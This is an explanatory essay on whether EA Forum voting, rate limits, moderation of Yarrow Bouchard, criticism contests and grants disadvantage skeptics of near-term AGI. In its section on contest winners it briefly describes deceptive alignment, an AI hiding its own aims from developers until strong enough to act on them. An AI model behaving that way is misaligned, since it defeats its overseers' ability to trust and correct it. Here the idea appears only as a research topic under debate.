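Taking the logarithm stops a few enormous scores from dominating, and adding 20 first keeps negative scores usable. If *b* is clearly below zero, established skeptics score worse than equally good writers on the other side. If *b* is near zero and *c* is negative, only skeptical newcomers are penalized. Rating skepticism on a finer scale could also show whether mild doubt scores better than flat denial. Comparing each author's posts only with each other would be cleaner, but too few people have written on both sides as Grace has. Detecting a 20 percent penalty would take roughly 400 posts on each side. Only 146 skeptical posts have the tag, so the raters would have to find untagged ones.

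An experiment could avoid the problem of judging quality. Researchers could write pairs of essays with the same structure, tone and standard of evidence but opposite conclusions, show each volunteer one essay from a pair at random, and ask how they would vote. But people who know they are in a study may follow the voting guidelines more carefully than they usually do.

Public scores don't show whether skeptical posts score low because many people dislike them or because a few people cast heavily weighted votes. Moderators could check this in the Forum's private voting records and publish the pattern without naming anyone. They could also ask a random sample of voters, right after they vote, why they voted as they did.

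In 2025 the Forum replaced the question beside the karma buttons, "How much do you like this overall?", with "Is this a valuable contribution?", as Cheng reported in June. If voters had been marking skeptical posts down because they disliked the conclusions, and if the new wording changed how they voted, those posts should have gained on other AI posts after the change. Instead, the median score of skeptical posts fell more than that of AI safety posts between 2024 and 2025. But the 2025 medians mix posts from before and after the change, and 11 of that year's 45 skeptical posts are by Bouchard or titotal, so a proper test would compare scores month by month.

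## Downvoted comments, posting limits and the Yarrow Bouchard dispute

Much of the arguing on the EA Forum happens in the comments. Votes there move a comment up or down the page, and an author who loses enough karma through downvotes can be limited to one comment a day.

### Two votes on each comment

The Forum counts agreement votes separately from karma, so a good comment arguing that AGI is decades away could have 20 karma and −15 agreement. The Forum's guide to norms, parts of which Lizka wrote while on the Forum's staff, suggests downvoting a comment that contains a relevant error or adds nothing. It suggests strongly downvoting one that contains many factual errors and bad reasoning, is manipulative, or seriously breaches the norms.

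Disagreement can still affect karma, because people who expect AGI soon will see bad reasoning in most arguments that it is far off. Yarrow Bouchard, one of the Forum's most active skeptics of near-term AGI, wrote that downvoting bad reasoning "will, statistically, amount to downvoting what you disagree with". She almost never downvotes bad reasoning herself, but if everyone followed her example, readers would lose their quickest way to flag a poor argument.

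Karma and agreement votes may also influence each other. A LessWrong user complained that when a factual comment has a negative agreement score, other voters tend to lower its karma too. Thomas Kwa, a regular commenter on the EA Forum, had a better impression of LessWrong, where he often saw unpopular opinions with high karma and many disagreement votes. He suggested comparing the two sites' voting data to check.

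### Limits on how often people can comment

In August 2025, Cheng announced that the EA Forum had replaced its few automatic posting limits with the ones LessWrong used. New users had been posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated text, and she hoped the limits would keep it down. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives these thresholds for comments as of January 2025:

| Author's record | Comments allowed |
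|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or less | 1 a day |
| Last 20 posts and comments at −1 or less, from 3 or more downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Last 20 at −5 or less, from 4 or more downvoters | 1 a day |
| Last 20 at −15 or less, from 4 or more downvoters, and total karma of 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| Last 20 at −30 or less in the past month, from 5 or more downvoters, and total karma of −1 or less | 1 a week |

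Agreement votes don't count towards these limits. The EA Forum's current numbers may differ, since Cheng expected to adjust them. LessWrong's team wrote that it had narrowed the escalating limits to users with negative total karma. Bouchard's total was positive when the EA Forum's software restricted her to one comment a day in late 2025, so positive karma evidently did not exempt her there.

An active user can cross the threshold quickly. Suppose someone's last 19 comments total 8 points, and four people have each downvoted one of them. If two readers then strongly downvote the twentieth comment, at 7 points each, the total falls to −6 and the user can comment only once a day. The rule requires several downvoters so that one angry person can't silence anyone. But the LessWrong developer who designed it conceded that people who write a lot collect downvoters even when most readers like their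 work, so a single strong downvote can push them past the threshold.

Bouchard said her limit would last until new comments had earned 25 net points. Kwa calculated that she averaged about 2.4 points per contribution, and at that rate she would need about 11 days to earn them. She could have deleted the unpopular comments but wrote, "I'd rather be rate limited than self-censor."

When Cheng announced the limits, the commenter Jason, who had explained that a score of −6 can arise in very different ways, warned that the limits might nearly ban people with unpopular views. He wanted limits to apply only when roughly two thirds of the votes on a user's work were negative, and he wanted a moderator to review cases involving established users. Cheng said the team would consider this when it reviewed the limits. After Bouchard was limited, Jason called one comment a day a soft suspension and argued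 that an established user deserved stronger safeguards. He had no evidence that anyone had voted improperly.

The limits could turn a mild bias among voters into a severe one. The developer's impression of LessWrong was that excellent dissenting comments do very well, but that weak comments usually gain a little karma if they support the consensus and lose a little if they oppose it. If the same is true of the EA Forum, two people who each write 20 equally mediocre comments could end up with very different scores. The one who expects AGI soon might average 1 point and finish on 20. The skeptic might average −0.5, finish on −10 and be limited to one comment a day, which is too few to keep up with a conversation.

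### Bouchard's complaint and the first replies

Bouchard said that Forum users had downvoted her for giving the standard definitions of machine learning terms, for pointing out a survey error that the researchers later corrected, and for making claims that prominent AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever had also made. Sometimes she was citing them directly. She argued that such comments could hardly be below the Forum's standard, so downvotes must be a poor guide to quality.

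The argument about experts is weaker than the other two. LeCun's support makes a claim respectable, but a reader who has seen the claim many times could fairly decide that repeating it adds nothing. The definitions are a better example if she had them right, because a correct definition helps anyone who was misusing the term. She said the person she was correcting had begun by accusing her of bad faith.

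Kwa, who averaged about 10 points per contribution, thought that downvoters often objected to Bouchard's reasoning and not just her conclusions. He advised her to use friendlier phrasing, give more context and worry less about individual downvotes. He acknowledged that his own opinions might be more popular. Bouchard replied that if he opened an anonymous account and argued just as carefully that near-term AGI was very unlikely, his average would drop sharply. This would be a good test, but nobody seems to have tried it.

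Kwa also thought that some voters react to signs that an author is an outsider, especially when the author repeats arguments that EA members believe they have already answered. He wasn't defending this habit. He expected to find it in most communities built around an ideology or a method, mainly among their least thoughtful voters. If he is right, an unfamiliar skeptic and a well-known one could write the same sentence and receive different scores. His advice to give more context was partly advice on how to avoid looking like an outsider. That might work, but skeptics would then have to establish their loyalty before making a point.

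Bouchard offered some evidence against her own complaint. She counted five people she had argued with at length over the previous two months and said three of them had changed their minds in some significant way. Two of the three had started out very confident. She was counting from memory and said this wasn't rigorous. Still, the result suggests that readers who engaged closely found her arguments more persuasive than her comments' scores implied, though people willing to argue at length are probably more open to persuasion than people who downvote and leave.

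Voters also liked several of Bouchard's most critical short pieces in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a series she began in 2023. In April 2025 she wrote that "the AGI thing has gotten completely out of hand" and that the movement might do better to close down, and that piece has 41 points. Her October 2025 piece arguing that AI is probably a financial bubble has 19, and her June 2026 offer to bet against AI progress has 27. The comments that triggered her automatic limit, by contrast, were replies under a post about MIRI.

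### The survey error

The survey is the one example that outsiders can check in detail. On 10 November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results from a panel of AI experts in a Forum post that now has 81 points. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Four days later, Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Respondents who expected much less had no suitable option, and the choices might have biased their answers towards faster progress.

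Within about eight hours, a commenter noticed "significant downvotes" and asked why. He guessed that people disliked the phrase "major flaw", but thought it was bad behaviour to silently downvote someone who had politely identified a real problem. David Mathers, a forecaster who had been arguing with Bouchard about AGI, later asked voters not to punish the post for being "a bit abrasive" or for opposing the EA consensus. The post recovered and now has 39 points, more than the median skeptical post of 2025.

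Bouchard eventually made three separate criticisms:

| Criticism | When she made it | The institute's response |
|---|---|---|
| The slow scenario is too fast to be the lowest option | Original post, 14 November | Largely defended the question |
| The results leave out that respondents chose the "best matching" scenario | 14 November, in the comments | Agreed on 17 November to add the words |
| The report presents a predicted share of votes as a probability | Developed in an edit on 20 November | Reworded the report by 2 December |

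The third criticism exposed the clearest error. The institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 10 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. On average, she would expect 26 percent of the panel to choose it (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). The report would have given her probability of rapid progress as 26 percent instead of 20.

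Bouchard couldn't persuade the institute of this, so she asked titotal to try. The institute had written that experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It then changed this to say that they expected 23 percent of the panel to choose that scenario, and made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its Forum announcement. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal credited Bouchard with catching the mistake. A member of the institute's team replied that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the 18-question survey.

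Bouchard's account of this episode is therefore broadly right. She found real mistakes, voters initially downvoted the post, and the researchers made corrections. But the first downvotes came when the post was mainly about the slow scenario, and the institute never accepted that criticism. Part of that criticism is also less convincing now, because AI's results in mathematics in 2026 already go well beyond a scenario in which AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". The early voters may have been wrong to downvote, but most of them were not rejecting the argument that later proved correct.

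Bouchard later wrote, apparently about the same survey, that she had received a brusque response and no apology or acknowledgement. The public exchange was friendlier. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, thanked her for her clear criticisms and promised changes, and she called his reply "helpful, cooperative, and open". Mathers admitted that he had misread the question, even though he had answered it as a panellist, and largely withdrew his claim that the survey should change her mind.

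### The moderators' decision

The moderators first contacted Bouchard in December 2025, when Toby Tremlett told her privately that they were temporarily limiting how often she could comment. In January they made the limit indefinite, at two comments a week, and warned that a full ban might follow. The moderators chose to impose this limit, which was separate from the automatic one she had run into earlier. Other users learned the details only later in 2026, when Bouchard explained why she could no longer join a discussion.

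She described it as "an editorial decision by the mods" about what kinds of disagreement they wanted on the site. She thought they preferred collaboration to criticism, or disagreed so deeply with how she reasoned that they considered the discussions unproductive. She added that she had found their explanation confusing and could be wrong.

Tremlett rejected almost all of this. He wrote that the moderators objected to how Bouchard argued with other users, not to her disagreeing. His main reason was repeated sneering and snark, which the Forum's rules forbid. He also cited long, draining disagreements that he attributed to overly literal readings and defensiveness. He recalled that in one week she had written almost a fifth of all the words on the Forum, and said her long comments were often full of misunderstandings that took others a lot of effort to clear up. He called critical voices crucial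 and thought she could be valuable "in small doses". He was giving his own view and hadn't consulted the other moderators about his reply.

Bouchard agreed that a pattern of sneering would justify a permanent ban, but denied sneering intentionally and said that other users had insulted her without visible consequences. She had privately asked Tremlett for examples, and he had said he didn't have time to provide them. She replied to the claim that she had written a fifth of a week's words with "that is buck wild. I was not aware of that," and said she would have responded if someone had told her at the time. When Tremlett called one of her replies snarky, she answered that she had been sincere. He then apologised for hurting her and accepted that she may not have meant to sound patronising.

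Other users mostly thought the limit was a mistake. Mathers found arguing with Bouchard stressful and thought her a bit reluctant to concede, but he valued her criticism and said she had spotted things others had missed. TFD thought voters and moderators were treating a critic more harshly than people who expressed popular views, some of whom had behaved worse. fergusq, who also opposed the limit, conceded that Bouchard had at times been "quite confrontational". One user thanked the moderators, saying that people with little spare time avoid discussions where they would have to answer very long comments.

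The complaint about volume is unrelated to her opinion of AGI. But limiting the number of comments is a crude remedy, because she could still write two enormous comments a week. Vasco Grilo didn't think writing a lot was a problem in itself, but suggested that if it was, a word limit would make more sense.

The complaint about misunderstandings is harder to separate from her views. A moderator who calls a comment a misunderstanding has to decide who is right, and someone who finds near-term AGI plausible will probably see more misunderstandings in a skeptic's comments. Bouchard persisted in her criticism of the survey and turned out to be right about the reporting error, but in November 2025 a reader could easily have thought that she was misreading a standard forecasting question and refusing to drop the subject. Such persistence can also waste a lot of other people's time when the critic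 is mistaken, and moderators can't always tell in advance whether the critic is right.

The Forum used to announce warnings and bans publicly, but Tremlett had come to prefer private messages because they embarrass people less. As a result, outsiders can't check whether users who expect AGI soon receive similar limits for similar behaviour. Bouchard said her reports of incivility had almost never produced a visible response. Tremlett said people who misused the laughing reaction to mock others had nearly always received at least a message. Both could be right, because people who file reports don't see private warnings. Tremlett acknowledged it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the decision herself, and said he would discuss bringing back public notices.

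### Separating stance from manner

Bouchard's case shows that the Forum has restricted a prominent skeptic and that such a restriction can follow from complaints about conduct. It doesn't show what would have happened to someone who wrote in the same way but expected AGI by 2030. The table shows how comments should score if voters cared only about manner or only about stance.

| Comment | If only manner matters | If only stance matters |
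|---|---|---|
| Polite, AGI is far off | Scores well | Scores badly |
| Snarky, AGI is far off | Scores badly | Scores badly |
| Polite, AGI is near | Scores well | Scores well |
| Snarky, AGI is near | Scores badly | Scores well |

A snarky skeptic's low scores fit both explanations, so polite skeptics and snarky believers are the ones worth studying. TFD suspects something slightly different from both, that voters and moderators forgive snark from people they agree with. If so, polite skeptics will do fine and only snarky skeptics will be penalized.

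Researchers could test this by asking people from both camps to rate the tone of replies from the same threads. The raters would need to see what each reply was answering, because a sharp reply to an insult is different from an unprovoked one. For the posting limits, moderators could remove the names from their private records of warnings and restrictions, then compare how they treated equally rude and equally prolific users on each side.

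Comparing Bouchard's own comments across subjects would be an easier check. She has written about communication, charity and LessWrong's record on covid-19 as well as AGI. If her replies about AGI score much lower than her equally sharp replies on subjects where most readers agree with her, her tone alone can't explain the difference.

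## Prizes and grants for skeptical work

In 2022 and 2023, organisations connected to EA announced three contests with cash prizes for criticism. One was open to criticism of anything in the movement, and the other two were for arguments that would change a large funder's beliefs about AI.

| Contest | Money offered | Judges | Winning entries | Winners arguing for lower risk or later AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
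| EA criticism contest, 2022 | $100,000, with another $100,000 possible | 13 named people, mostly from EA organisations | 31 | 1 |
| Future Fund AI worldview prize, 2022 | Up to $1.5 million for one entry | The fund itself, with outside forecasters as a check | None, because the fund collapsed | None |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | Anonymous Open Philanthropy employees | 6 | 6 |

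### A contest for any criticism of EA

The first contest offered $20,000 to winners, $5,000 to runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions. An extra $100,000 was for work likely to change the movement's course significantly. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest EA criticism and red teaming*, wrote that good criticism is often thankless work, so they expected people to produce too little of it. They also wanted to dispel "pluralistic ignorance", in which people underestimate how many others share their doubts.

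At least two judges would read each entry, and no judge could veto a winner. The main test was how far an entry changed a judge's mind about something important. The organisers also hoped for entries that recommended specific changes and took account of existing replies. Critics could enter anonymously, and anyone who referred someone else's winning work could earn 5 percent of the prize. Anonymity helped critics who feared exposure, but the judging criteria still favoured people who knew the movement well. An outside opponent would struggle to find existing replies, and someone who wanted EA to close down would have few constructive changes to suggest.

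The organisers received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them, including one private entry. Of the 30 public winning entries, only Jennifer Lin's gave a reason to expect AGI later, and none argued that an AI catastrophe was unlikely.

Lin won $20,000 for a review of "biological anchors", a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that many EA members relied on for their AI timelines. Cotra estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain and with evolution. Lin questioned whether 2022 methods would scale to AGI. Lin also doubted that evolution could set an upper limit on the computing power required, since nobody knew how to specify a set of designs that contained a working one and that a computer could search efficiently. The judges thought these criticisms addressed the core of the report, but complained that Lin hadn't said how people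 should form a view on timelines instead. This was an extra demand, since a critic can show that a forecast is badly supported without having a better one, but Lin still won a top prize.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of EA's claims about existential risk, won $1,000 for a post arguing that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to consider preventing it enormously valuable, unless they also expect the danger to pass soon. The judges gave another $1,000 to the person who wrote the top comment on his post, for supplying counterarguments they thought he should have addressed.

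AI skeptics may have won little because few of them entered. But at least one credible skeptical entry, James Fodor's critique of AI takeover scenarios, did not win a prize, though one of the judges later listed it as a personal favourite.

The contest did reward criticism of powerful organisations. Sempere received $5,000 for arguing that Open Philanthropy had done less good with $200 million spent on criminal justice reform than with its global health grants. Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was on the judging panel, but judges with a conflict of interest recused themselves. Alex Bates, a self-described relative outsider to EA, won $25,000 for two posts on how GiveWell (the movement's best-known charity evaluator) and others handle uncertainty in their models.

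The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange. One entry warned that relying on Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest for the movement. It won nothing, although a judge highlighted it afterwards. FTX collapsed soon after the results. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* complained that the top prizes had gone to "incremental suggestions on heavily trodden topics" while the judges ignored the person pointing at the real problem. The complaint relies partly on hindsight, but the judges did pass over a criticism of the people paying for the prizes.

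Mowshowitz argued that the contest was mainly meant for criticism that stayed within EA's framework, and listed 21 assumptions he thought it rested on. Many of the judges disagreed, but the panel gave him $1,000.

Another judge, who read 170 entries, reported in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that they contained dozens of new points, but that most people repeated the same criticisms, some of which went back to 2011. The judge thought this repetition could mean that EA doesn't respond to its critics, that critics don't read one another, or that there are only a few natural objections.

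### The $1.5 million prize that nobody won

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered much larger sums for arguments about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow", and that they wanted to find out quickly because the answer would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. MacAskill, one of the five authors, had offered on the Forum nine months earlier to fund critics.

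The fund published its own probabilities and promised $500,000 to anyone who moved one of them to a set threshold. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to move the fund that far, calculated with Bayes' rule. A value of 2 means the evidence is twice as likely if the entrant is right than if the entrant is wrong.

| Question | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Strength needed | Upper threshold | Strength needed |
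|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 2.3 | 35% | 3.1 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 2.3 | 45% | 3.3 |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | No prize | – |

The rules therefore slightly favored skeptics over people who thought the fund wasn't worried enough. The gap was wider for the $1.5 million prizes. Lowering the estimate of catastrophe from 15 percent to 3 percent would take evidence with a strength of 5.7, while raising it to 75 percent would take 17. For AGI by 2043, the figures were 8.1 and 12. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best standard critique of any of its positions. The announcement named earlier essays by Robin Hanson, Holden Karnofsky and Ben Garfinkel as the kind of work that might have won this prize.

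The fund recognised that skeptics might not trust it to judge them fairly, since its judging required people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. It therefore planned to have a separate panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000.

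But a skeptic still had to get the judges' attention. The fund did not promise to read every entry, and expected a winning argument to attract "a lot of positive attention" or a recommendation from someone it trusted. The superforecasters would see only a selection of highly upvoted or nominated entries. If Forum voters were biased against skeptics, that bias would have affected both rounds of judging. Muendel's "AGI Isn't Close", the lowest-scoring skeptical post on the Forum's skepticism page, was an entry for this prize. It may have deserved its −8 points, but with that score the superforecasters would probably never have seen it.

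FTX filed for bankruptcy less than two months after the announcement. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. By then the offer had attracted skeptical writing. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's counterarguments and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI would change the world but not take it over by outscheming everyone. These writers lost their chance of a prize because FTX failed, not because of their conclusions.

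### Six winners more skeptical than their judges

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller replacement, described in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). The contest offered $225,000 and accepted work published since the day the Future Fund announced its prize. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070.

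Each entry would first be checked blind for good faith. Judges would then choose at least 24 finalists, and then six winners. Two thirds of the marks were for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third was for clarifying concepts. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. The judges' names were kept secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one judge's opinions.

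The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed these six:

| Prize | Winner | Subject or claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities |
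| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Advanced AI is less than 1 percent likely to become deceptive by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Starting estimates for AI catastrophe and takeover, based on comparable events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably won't cause an existential catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | The estimated risk shrinks once uncertainty about each step is modelled |

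In the comments, Schukraft described the winning entries as "more skeptical of AI risks than we are", and was not surprised, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. Two entrants challenged those views from the other direction, but neither won. Greg Colbourn argued that AGI would lead to doom by default, and Marius Hobbhahn gave reasons to expect AGI sooner than Cotra's report implied. Skeptics received all the prize money in this contest, and Bates won a second $25,000 a year after the first.

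The judges made clear that they didn't accept every winning argument. They liked some entries for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected, because that made the disagreement easier to discuss. Judging entries this way is close to the opposite of scrutinizing skeptics more harshly.

Forum voters had been less impressed. Pope's essay, a joint first-prize winner, has 43 points and Wheaton's has 54, both close to the median for skeptical posts from 2023. Bates's post, which won a third prize, has 111. A link to Cohen's essay, posted seven months after the award, has 19. Several entries that won nothing scored higher than Pope's and Wheaton's, including two listed on EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page: Geoffrey Miller's prediction that a moral backlash would slow AGI development (145 points) and "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (98 points), posted by Ted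 Sanders.

An essay can therefore get a modest score even when experts who disagree with it consider it excellent. Many of the Forum's voters were choosing what to read or recommend, while the judges had agreed to study technical essays that challenged their own beliefs. The prizes don't show that voters were biased against Pope or Wheaton, because the skeptical entries by Miller and Sanders did well with the same voters.

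### What the winning essays argued, and how readers answered

People who expect a sharp left turn treat the sudden growth of human abilities as a precedent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributed that growth to culture, which let humans pass on much of what they had learned, while almost everything earlier animals learned was lost when they died. Pope argued that this was a one-time gain from fixing a very wasteful process, and that AI training doesn't waste learning in the same way.

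Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* addressed the fear that an AI with its own aims will pretend to share its developers' aims until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Wheaton left an earlier version of the post online because of the discussion in its comments. For the contest version, Wheaton thanked Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have both written extensively about the dangers of AI, for comments that helped clarify the argument.

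The winning essay by Halperin and his co-authors used interest rates to argue that investors did not expect AGI soon. If they did, they would save less now, because they would expect to be either much richer or dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Long-term rates were not high enough to reflect such expectations, so either the markets were wrong or AGI wasn't close.

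Several readers thought the essay had won too easily. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and still stood by it. Another commenter thought markets obviously weren't expecting AGI and could not see what the judges had learned. Matthew Barnett thought it useful to test even an obvious belief precisely, but pointed out that the prospect of AGI might push interest rates down by making people save more, for instance to avoid missing out on huge relative gains. Sanders defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake had an incentive to be right, so their indifference was at least some evidence against early AGI.

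The argument over Bates's essay was about which average to use. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely, and the chance of doom is 1 percent in the first, 10 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third. The ordinary average is about 24 percent. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root, giving about 11 percent here. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought the ordinary average was the right one for Bates's data and put it at 9.7 percent. Jaime Sevilla replied that the geometric mean of odds had performed best when forecasters combined their predictions of complex events.

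Sevilla thought a bigger problem was the assumption that people's estimates for one step of the argument are unrelated to their estimates for the next. For example, a catastrophe might require two steps, with half of the respondents thinking each step is 90 percent likely and the other half thinking each is 10 percent likely. The average for each step is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. But the pessimists' overall estimate is 81 percent and the optimists' is 1 percent, which average 41 percent. Multiplying the averages can therefore understate the respondents' average estimate of the risk.

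These are real objections to method, and some came from people who were open to the essay's conclusion. Stein-Perlman, who was blunter about the winners in general, called the Bates essay "methodologically doomed" and worried that Open Philanthropy's prestige would lead people to rely on weak posts. Mowshowitz wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* because Pope had won first prize, and a second writer published a rebuttal for the same reason. A prize can therefore bring a skeptical essay much tougher scrutiny than it would otherwise get.

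### How much the judges changed their minds

Commenting on the results, Chris Leong asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy now was. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view and that the winning entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton".

That outcome is odd for a contest that awarded two thirds of its marks for changing judges' beliefs. Suppose a judge started with a 20 percent estimate of catastrophe, and each of the five winning essays about risk was weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If all five were independent and new to the judge, the estimate should have fallen to about 3 percent. The essays may have been weaker than that, overlapped, or repeated points the judges already knew. Or the judges may have dismissed the essays one at a time without considering their combined weight.

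Another commenter asked whether any submission had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the rules described. The announcement names no such case. It also doesn't separate the arguments that persuaded the judges from those they merely found well put. Mowshowitz wanted to build on the results but said this made it hard to know what to do with them. He expected most of the effort by authors and judges to be wasted.

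### Who should judge a challenge to a funder

When Open Philanthropy announced the contest, Thorstad had asked it to include outside judges. He argued that homogeneous groups tend towards groupthink, and that EA, whose members choose to join and argue mostly online, had most of the risk factors. He wrote that foundations offering scientific prizes normally put at most one or two of their own people on the panel and fill the rest with leading experts. He added that they also allow at least six months for original research and don't discourage long submissions. Open Philanthropy had given entrants less than three months from the announcement, though older work could qualify, and warned that it would find pieces over 5,000 words harder to engage with.

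Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink and called it somewhat underappreciated in EA. He also worried that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they were unfamiliar with that person's way of arguing. The organisers had considered outside judges, but they wanted to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. Other commenters agreed, and one pointed out that Open Philanthropy would gain nothing from an essay that won over an outside judge with arguments its own staff found unconvincing.

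David Mathers, who put the chance that misaligned AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 1,000, thought this missed Thorstad's point. Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on a diverse panel's judgement instead of its own staff's if the panel is more likely to be right.

Both sides had a good case, because they wanted the contest for different purposes. Open Philanthropy's staff were the right judges of what had changed their minds. But the contest is weak evidence that the funder weighs skeptical arguments correctly, because the staff were grading challenges to their own judgement. The Future Fund's superforecaster panel would have provided an outside check, but it never met.

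### Cremer's reply

Cremer had dismissed contests of this kind before Open Philanthropy's opened. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, published in Vox in January 2023, she wrote that EA members "patted themselves on the back for running an essay competition", left 253 comments on the paper she wrote with Kemp, and changed nothing that could have made a difference. She was presumably referring to the 2022 criticism contest.

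In February 2022, two months after MacAskill's offer to help critics, she spent an hour in his office arguing for measures that would stop a few people from controlling decisions. She wanted rewards for disagreeing with leaders and for whistleblowing, reports on conflicts of interest, less dependence on EA donors, and grants chosen democratically. She then emailed MacAskill and his team at the Forethought Foundation, a research group, listing the steps needed to test decentralised grantmaking. MacAskill told her that the leaders' opinions were quite diverse. As far as she could tell, none of her suggestions was adopted.

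The contest led to at least one change, so Cremer was wrong if she meant that it changed nothing at all. One winning entry argued that GiveWell had overestimated the long-term benefits of deworming programmes. GiveWell agreed that its model needed correcting, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million. But GiveWell already welcomed this kind of correction to its spreadsheets. Cremer wanted the people in charge to give up some of their power, which an essay prize doesn't make them do.

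Her complaint fits the 2023 contest better than the one she was writing about. Open Philanthropy found strong challenges to its views on AI, paid for them and reported little change in its judges' beliefs. The same thing would have happened if its beliefs were roughly right and these were the best challenges available. Vaintrob and colleagues had argued that testing an idea is worthwhile even when it survives, because people can then rely on it more freely. To show that her complaint didn't apply, the judges would have had to say what they thought was wrong with each winning argument.

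Contests also do little about the shortage of full-time skeptics that titotal described. Open Philanthropy's prize money averaged about $1,700 per entry, compared with about $350 in the 2022 contest, and only 4 percent of Open Philanthropy's entrants won anything. Such sums can reward someone for finishing an essay, but nobody could plan a year's research around them. The 2022 contest's organisers offered to help people find money in advance for larger projects, and said they might deduct it from any prize.

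### Grants to skeptics and their institutions

The Forecasting Research Institute received far more than any contest winner. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling $6.3 million over three years, 28 times the total prize money in the AI Worldviews Contest. The institute had just finished a tournament in which forecasters and specialists estimated the risks of human extinction and tried to persuade one another. When the institute published the results in 2023, Open Philanthropy, which had not funded the tournament, awarded them a separate $75,000 prize and called them "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

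This is probably the strongest evidence that researchers can publish skeptical findings without losing Open Philanthropy's support. The institute held a multimillion-dollar grant from Open Philanthropy when it published results that undercut the funder's beliefs, and it received a bonus for them. However, funding the institute is different from funding a researcher to argue that AI risk is exaggerated, because the institute measures what forecasters think and its next study could just as easily support the case for alarm.

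Some EA money also went to places where many researchers doubted AI risk. Cremer named Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried among the EA donors who supported institutions such as the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good. Thorstad worked there, and MacAskill wrote in a Forum comment that most of its researchers were "pretty sceptical of AI x-risk" (existential risk). In 2024 the institute published a summary of Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI would rapidly become far more intelligent than humans. The summary has 47 points on the Forum.

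In the same comment, MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said that he had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. Meanwhile, the movement's donors were supporting an institute full of skeptics. Researchers can receive funding for skeptical work and still feel social pressure against it, because their friends and their funders are usually different people.

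Another example is AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded. In 2019, it published a conversation with Robin Hanson, an economist who has long disputed the case for a sudden AI takeover. The conversation is still on the short reading list at the top of the EA Forum's skepticism page.

In contrast to these examples, Cremer quoted a message from someone who had tried criticising "the system" in EA and said that somebody then "decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". This is one of the few direct claims that someone was refused a grant because of their criticism. But the anonymous writer did not mention AI or say which funder was involved, what the criticism was or how they learned the reason for the refusal. Cremer also said she had received about a dozen supportive private messages. One sender said they had been "too cowardly" to post publicly for fear of being "canceled".

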